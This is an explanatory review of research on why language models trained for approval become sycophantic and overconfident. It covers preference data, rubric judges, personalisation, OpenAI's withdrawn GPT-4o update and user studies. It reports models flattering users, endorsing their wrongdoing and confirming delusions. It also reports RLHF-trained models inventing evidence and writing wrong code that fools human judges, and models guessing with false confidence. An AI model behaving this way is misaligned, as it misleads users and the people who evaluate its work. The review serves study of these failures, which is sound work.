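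The analysis covers three sets of preference data that differ in who did the judging. In HH-RLHF, paid raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's votes come from the site's visitors, and Community Alignment's come from annotators in five countries. An AI grader rated each answer from 0, for strongly challenging the user's claim, to 6, for explicitly endorsing it. The grader also labelled the claim, using categories such as valid, invalid and contested. The margin is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

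| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
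| Margin on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small, and in HH-RLHF raters favoured agreement much more on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They mention an earlier study of four preference datasets by Cheng and colleagues, which also found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic.

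The results look worse for Chatbot Arena, where the margin for agreement was 23.4 points when a visitor made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the largest margin reported. The margin also grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena visitors are the closest of the three groups to ordinary users expressing a momentary preference, so the result counts against training directly on users' choices in cases where bad advice does the most harm.

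Community Alignment's annotators wrote their own requests, as Arena visitors do, yet they slightly preferred less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. Writing the request oneself therefore cannot be enough to produce a strong bias towards agreement. The annotators may have approached the task more thoughtfully because it concerned values. They also chose among four answers from one model, which had been told to vary the values expressed, and most pairs were equally agreeable.

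These margins are raw differences. Two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and if the better model is also the more agreeable, its other strengths will inflate the margin. Sharma and colleagues tried to separate agreement from such qualities, and in that respect their analysis is better evidence about what raters reward. Both teams found a modest tilt towards agreement in HH-RLHF, and they differ mainly in how much sycophancy they think this tilt explains.

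The grader was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model. Its labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 examples and expert judgements on 93 per cent of another 99. This accuracy is good, but an error rate of 7 or 8 per cent is large compared with Community Alignment's margins, and a consistent bias in the grader could reverse their sign. Two other AI graders gave overall margins in the same direction. The study comes from Meta, which trains its own assistants and created Community Alignment, the dataset that looks best here. That is a reason for others to repeat the analysis, which the published code should make easier.

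### Judges that follow a rubric

If human raters explain only part of the problem, AI judges may explain some of the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia see their results as support for feedback from written rules or AI oversight, which could avoid raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a written rule can introduce the same bias.

Researchers had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy, but some rubrics still defined the value as agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, 40 times, using an AI judge whose rubric emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite.

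After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.93 per cent for the models trained on the opposites. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at almost 6 points. Compared with a neutral judge, the emphasised rubrics added only 2 points.

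Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched more than 3,000 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a kind-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often companies' rubrics do so. This matters for the view that an assistant's standard should come from its role, because developers have to turn a word like "care" into instructions that a judge can apply. A rubric for a good adviser could reward patience and still penalise an answer that leaves the mistake in the costs uncorrected.

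### Assistants that know their user

A model can also become more agreeable after training. Many assistants now receive a summary of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, with each request. Kirk and colleagues warned that personalised models might confirm their users' beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this in 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and written for invented users.

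Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points for GPT‑4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user. A long personal conversation raised agreement by about 2 points even when it came from a different person, while an equally long exchange about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points.

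The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. This suggests that developers could reduce it by controlling when the model sees the profile, for example by leaving it out while the model checks a cost table. The users were synthetic and the messages were chosen to be tempting, so the 7 points measure how sensitive models are, not how often real users get bad advice. Even so, this was the largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, and no rater or reward model acts at that stage, although earlier training may have taught the models to use a profile this way.

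This result is most troubling for the view that a model should serve what its users choose, because that view favours personalisation. The risk is also highest with users who badly want a yes. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

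OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT‑4o shows several of these influences in a widely used product. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that the model was going wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's second account, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

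In its first account, published within days, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback. In its second, it blamed the combination of a reward for thumbs-up ratings, better use of the assistant's memory of its users, and fresher data. These changes had arrived together, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

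Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but its standard behaviour tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial could not reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had biased the training signal.

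The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but much weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Thumbs ratings may have been the main cause, or they may have mattered only in combination with memory. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In its first account, it also promised more personalisation, which gives users more control. Later evidence from Meta suggests that personalisation could also increase agreement with users' mistakes.

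### Whether warmth lowers accuracy

Many users who missed GPT‑4o valued its warmth, and defenders of strict honesty reply that an assistant can be both warm and accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer makes it less reliable. They had GPT‑4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real conversations with ChatGPT in a warmer style. Their instructions, which appear in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to preserve every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers, without using raters' choices or a reward model.

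The warm models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. A sad person with a mistaken medical belief would therefore be among those a warm model like this serves worst.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so training had not generally damaged them. They wrote shorter answers, but the increase was still 7 points after adjusting for length. The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better. Instructing a model to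 be warm had a similar effect to training it to be warm, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

These results show that training for a warm style can lower accuracy even when every training example is meant to keep its facts, but they do not prove that warmth must have this effect. The rewriting instructions asked for validation of feelings, and a model might extend that to beliefs. The models are also older than those now in use, and companies' training is more elaborate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but had not tried it. In the business-plan case, the model in such an example would acknowledge how much the user wants to leave the job and then say plainly that the costs are wrong.

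### Agreement without anyone to please

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that a model often treats a user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight, so some apparent sycophancy may have little to do with approval. They gave multiple-choice questions to two of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models and to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed such claims from users, but did so far more often when the claims seemed to come from an expert or a reference work. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

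The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, although a model trying to please the user should have become more accurate when told that only the grader would see its answer. But an unsupported claim still swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

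This weakens the case for blaming raters but does not rule out their influence, since preference training could itself have taught models to overrate what users tell them. Questions with fixed answers also reveal little about praise for a business plan. The finding matters most for remedies, which should leave a model able to change its answer when a user finds a real error in its arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted well-supported suggestions much less often, including ones that would have corrected its own mistakes. Instructions against sycophancy had this effect too.

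### How a small bias can have a large effect

Even if raters only slightly prefer agreement, training on their choices can make a model much more sycophantic. HH-RLHF's margin of 10.6 points means the more agreeable answer wins 55.3 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win for each side. This corresponds to a score gap of ln(55.3/44.7), or about 0.21. Starting from an even split, pressure 3 would raise the more agreeable answer's share to 65 per cent, and pressure 10 would raise it to 89 per cent.

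An average can also hide opposite effects. On invalid moral claims, the same calculation at pressure 3 raises the agreeing answer from 50 to 81 per cent with Chatbot Arena's margin, but lowers it to 47 per cent with Community Alignment's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia similarly found that selection increased sycophancy on some questions and reduced it on others. The calculated figures only illustrate the mechanism, since a real reward model learns from many qualities at once and real training stops short of the optimum.

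A model could also learn sycophancy from raters who never prefer a falsehood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly reward agreement, and the model may learn that agreement is rewarded in general. In that case, it would help to add more examples in which the user is wrong and the preferred answer corrects the user, but not to teach raters to be less fond of flattery.

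### Separating the causes

None of these studies isolates what raters contribute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured raters' choices but trained no model on them, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models without such choices, and OpenAI changed several things at once. A better experiment would start from one model and train four versions of it on the same requests and candidate answers. Two versions would learn from raters' original choices, and the other two from the same choices reweighted so that answers that agree with the user no longer win more often when the user is wrong. In each pair, an AI judge would supply part of the reward, using a neutral rubric for one version and a supportive rubric for the other. The researchers would then test every version with no user profile, with a stranger's profile and with the user's own.

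| If the main cause is | The expected result |
|---|---|
| Raters' choices | The versions trained on the original choices endorse more errors, even with a neutral rubric and no profile |
| The rubric | The versions with the supportive rubric endorse more errors, whichever choices they learned from |
| Personalisation | All four versions do about equally well without a profile and worse with the user's own |

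The causes may also combine. If errors rose sharply only when the researchers used the original choices and the supportive rubric together, the result would resemble OpenAI's account of changes that looked harmless separately. The researchers would need to repeat the training at several levels of pressure, because a bias that is undetectable at pressure 1 may be obvious at pressure 10.

Researchers testing whether raters reward agreement over truth should use more than one starting model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained eight combinations of two models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. They then asked each trained model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the replies how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind.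 The choice of starting model seemed to affect this balance more than the feedback or the training method. If that holds for sycophancy, researchers who use only one starting model could mistake its existing tendencies for an effect of the raters.

Finally, the test should include users who are right and have good evidence, so a model that never changes its answer does not pass as honest. People should also grade a sample of the answers, and some of these graders should know the subject well enough to find the mistake in the costs.

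## Whether training for approval makes models overconfident

An answer without flattery can still mislead a user by sounding too sure. Suppose an assistant says flatly that the rent in a user's business plan is too low, when it has only a rough idea of local rents. The user can't tell that the assistant is unsure. If raters choose confident answers over tentative ones, training on their choices could teach a model to sound confident regardless of what it knows. Some researchers put more of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give no credit for admitting ignorance.

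### What humility means for a model

Intellectual humility in a person is, roughly, knowing the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to act on that awareness. For a model, part of this is calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 cost estimates with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct. Hedging everything does not make a model well calibrated, because a model that says "perhaps" about sums it always gets right is understating its confidence.

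Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer zero confidence. A humble model also has to recognise which questions it can't answer and say "I don't know" to them.

An assistant should change its answer when the user gives a reason, such as a landlord's quote, and keep it when the user only repeats an objection. An assistant that backs down at almost every challenge, as Claude 1.3 did, is as unreliable about what it knows as one that never backs down.

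### Why certainty wins approval

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose choices make up preference data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. Both studies used old models, so they are better evidence of how the bias arises than of how large it is now.

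Suppose raters with such a bias compare two wordings of the same estimate, "The rent will be $2,000" and "The rent may be around $2,000, but ask an agent". They can't check the figure, and 60 out of 100 choose the first. By the same calculation as for flattery, training at pressure 3 would raise the confident wording's share from 50 to 77 per cent, and by the same amount whether the figure was right or wrong.

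Raters who could check the rent would presumably penalise a confident error. Their instructions also matter, and those OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors may even have led to too much hedging. Developers can therefore counteract raters' preference for certainty.

Users are prone to the same mistake as raters. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who read a model's ordinary explanation tended to overestimate the accuracy of its answer. Longer explanations increased their trust even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, but their explanations did not convey it.

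### Raters who became worse at finding errors

If training on approval changed only a model's tone, raters could learn to ignore the tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training also makes a model's mistakes harder to find. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks with known answers. The models either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, or wrote a program to solve a given problem.

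The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They did not know whether the model behind an output had been through preference training.

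For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

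| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, before | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, after | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

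The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the case shown in the middle column, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

On the reading task, both the earlier and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained ones did it more convincingly, for example with invented statistics. They also argued consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. On the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read after training and passed the judges' own tests. One passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the first test the judge tried.

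The judges spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the task and reward, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

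Wen and colleagues measured how convincing the outputs became, not how confident the models claimed to be. On the reading task, judges became more likely to call a wrong answer certainly correct, but this finding is rough because the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting they were unsure. The models were small, and experts without a time limit might have caught more of the errors. In the programming task, a weak automatic test stood in for human approval, so the result is evidence about bad tests as much as about raters.

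### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucinations in a way that doesn't depend on raters. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Some arise naturally when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly ever seen a person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

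Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing a birthday, guessing earns it

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average

while abstaining earns 0. Guessing can never do worse than abstaining under this rule. Now suppose each error costs 3 points. The same guess earns

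0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points

and abstaining, still worth 0, is better. With a chance p of being right, the average score is p − 3 × (1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. More generally, a penalty of L makes an answer worthwhile only above a confidence of L / (1 + L). That is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' requests, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

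Their 2026 paper shows how this scoring can rank models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score about −2.10 and GPT-5-mini about −0.46. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2, so it had declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

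In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each question. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. These were leading models, though their developers have since released successors.

### How far each cause explains the problem

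Right-or-wrong tests explain why a model answers when it should abstain. They explain its tone less well, because a test that marks only the final answer gives "certainly 1962" and "possibly 1962" the same score. Raters who dislike hedging would reward the first wording, so the tests can encourage a model to guess and the raters can encourage it to state the guess confidently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names both causes.

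Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely. Training for approval may have contributed, but any reward for the best answer can have this effect. Suppose a model gives option C an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it earns a point for each correct choice, it scores best by choosing C every time. Training therefore pushes the probability that it chooses C towards 100 per cent, while C is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

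Experiments without raters support this reading. Mehul Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), found that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsened calibration. People who put truth and honesty first often propose replacing approval with checkable results. That would remove the reward for flattery, but a model could still learn to sound more certain than it should.

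Kalai and colleagues' own case is less direct, because they show that common tests favour guessing but not how strongly companies' training responds to those tests. Three of the four authors worked or had worked for OpenAI, and their emphasis on public leaderboards draws attention away from companies' private choices. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model declined to answer 63 per cent of SimpleQA's questions, so a developer can evidently accept a lower accuracy score in return for fewer errors.

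Training for approval doesn't always make matters worse. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 when it had the source text. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat test scores and reward models as related cases of optimising an imperfect measure, but they don't claim that a single cause explains every failure. Their caution seems right. Wen and colleagues provide good evidence that training for approval can make errors more convincing, but no experiment described here shows how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from raters and how much from tests.

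### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues did this and also had the model answer twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The table gives the results on SimpleQA. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the score subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated and check |
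|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the check helped further. But when the question did not mention a rule, the check lowered all four accuracy figures, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Accuracy also does not distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy partly because it declined about a third of the questions, but its share of errors was about 30 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for GPT-5 (the first column of numbers minus the third).

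OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. Changing the scoreboards would remove an incentive to guess, but would not by itself change what raters prefer.

Other remedies change the training. Leng and colleagues adjusted reward models so that they no longer favoured high stated confidence for its own sake, which reduced calibration error in two small models without a marked loss of performance. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and rewarded it with

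c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if it states 20 per cent, and −0.45 if it states 90. Honest confidence always scores best. In their experiments this improved calibration without lowering accuracy. It needs an answer key, however, so it can't be applied directly to advice about resigning from a job.

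Rewording a model's explanations can help without further training. When Steyvers and colleagues changed explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps only to the extent that the internal confidence is accurate, and a model may be confident in a false answer.

### What humility costs

Caution reduces correct answers as well as wrong ones. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro lost about one in seven of its correct answers and Grok 4 lost more than one in four. The check also requires three calls to the model instead of one. Users may tire of constant qualifications, and some may switch to an assistant that always gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues did not measure whether users switch, but they note that reducing hallucinations often lowers accuracy scores, which discourages developers from adopting such methods.

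How cautious an assistant should be is partly a question of values. A wrong guess at what an abbreviation stands for does little harm, but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. No single penalty for wrong answers suits both cases, and users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. Someone therefore has to choose a default, and there is a good case for taking users' preferences into account. A user can reasonably ask for a best guess at 30 per cent confidence, but that gives the assistant no reason to present the guess as 90 per cent certain.

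With the business plan, an assistant could state firmly that the cost column is added up wrong, say that the rent is probably too low, and admit that it has no basis for predicting first-year sales. If the user needs a sales figure anyway, it could give a range, explain its assumptions and suggest a cheap way to find out more, such as taking advance orders before resigning. A confident forecast is more satisfying, and a rater with thirty seconds might well prefer it.

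## Whether pleasing answers harm the people who choose them

Giving users the answers they choose can satisfy their momentary preferences without serving their considered ones. Liang and colleagues showed this in their shopping experiment, where customers rated a misleading assistant well until they learned what they had bought. A television's resolution is easy to check, but people also ask assistants whether they treated a friend badly or should leave a partner, and it is much harder to tell whether a pleasing answer to such a question harmed them.

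### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence on personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026). It studies social sycophancy, the paper's term for approving of users' actions, opinions or self-image. A model can flatter in this way while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who admits to doing wrong that they did what was right for them.

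Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on three collections of text. These included posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

| Material | Number | People took the writer's side | Models took the writer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
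| Descriptions of harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

One Reddit user wrote that they had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Readers replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT‑4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

The article's headline result, that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, makes sense only as a difference in percentage points. On advice questions, people affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time. The models averaged 87 per cent, according to the counts for each model in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The gap is therefore 48 percentage points, and models took the user's side more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase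 of 49 per cent would have put the models at only about 58 per cent. The headline figure may be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, which is 48.7.

The researchers told the models to reply to the Reddit posts only with a verdict, but the rates for advice questions and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear position. On the advice questions, this excluded 57 to 86 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the model, and 68 per cent of the human ones. If we count every reply, models explicitly approved in about 25 per cent of cases and people in 12 per cent, so the ratio is still about two to one. For the harmful acts, counting every reply lowers the models' rate of explicit approval from the published 47 per cent to about 10 per cent. However, some of the omitted replies helped the user without objecting, and users may take that as approval.

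Models also differed widely. When they took a clear position on a harmful act, DeepSeek-V3 approved of it 71 per cent of the time and a small Qwen model 22 per cent. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since released newer models. The human replies came mostly from popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend's advice. But Cheng and colleagues report similar results for the Reddit disputes when they used paid online workers' judgements instead.

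### What approval did to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post. In one post, a man had told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT‑4o had sided with the writer. The researchers randomly gave each participant either an approving reply or one that said they were in the wrong.

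In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of a chatbot. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings differed between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

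| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own disputes, the closest of the three situations to ordinary use. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person in it. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

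People nonetheless preferred the approving chatbot. After the live chat, they rated its answers 9 per cent higher than the disapproving chatbot's, trusted its competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who relied on these ratings would choose the version that made people less willing to apologise.

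A warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. These results suggest that labels offer little protection, and that an assistant could be friendly without having this effect as long as it did not endorse what the user had done. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, the approving chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, while the disapproving one raised it much more often, which may explain the effect.

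The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral version. A one-point difference in certainty between people who received approval and people who received disapproval could mean that approval raised certainty, disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often read neutral replies as approval. The same weakness affects the finding about preferences. Participants in the live chat preferred the approving chatbot to one instructed to condemn them, but this is little evidence of whether they would prefer flattery to a friendly reply that pointed out one mistake. In the business-plan example, the founder chooses between praise and a correction of the costs, and the study did not test a choice of that kind.

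The effect also may not have been harmful in every case. The researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. All participants gave their ratings immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or asked the other person what had happened.

### Risky conversations with Claude

Laboratory studies show what an assistant can do to people, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers call it "disempowerment" when an assistant makes people's beliefs less accurate, or moves their judgements or actions away from their own values. The table applies their three categories to the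 business plan. The rates for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | An example with the business plan | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms costs that are wrong | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user asks which matters more, security or independence, and adopts the assistant's answer | 1 in 2,100 |
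| Actions | The assistant writes a resignation letter and the user sends it unchanged, though it misstates why they are leaving | 1 in 6,000 |

These examples would be mild or moderate. Severe cases include an assistant confirming a user's delusion, or a user handing over decisions in many parts of life. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category. Even so, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which severe distortion of beliefs was possible.

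About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some severe cases, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" to users who believed they were under surveillance. In others, it called users' partners toxic or wrote messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Users usually asked for these answers and rarely questioned them. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because some people want the assistant to decide for them.

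Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it cannot be explained only by people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

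Approval fell below average when the text suggested that the potential harm had become real, with users seeming to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent a message Claude had written and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so lower ratings are partly to be expected. The result shows that some users regretted what they did, but not how many of the people who approved at first would later change their minds.

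Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most showed no regret. Asking them later whether the advice had been good would not have revealed a problem, because they still believed what Claude had told them.

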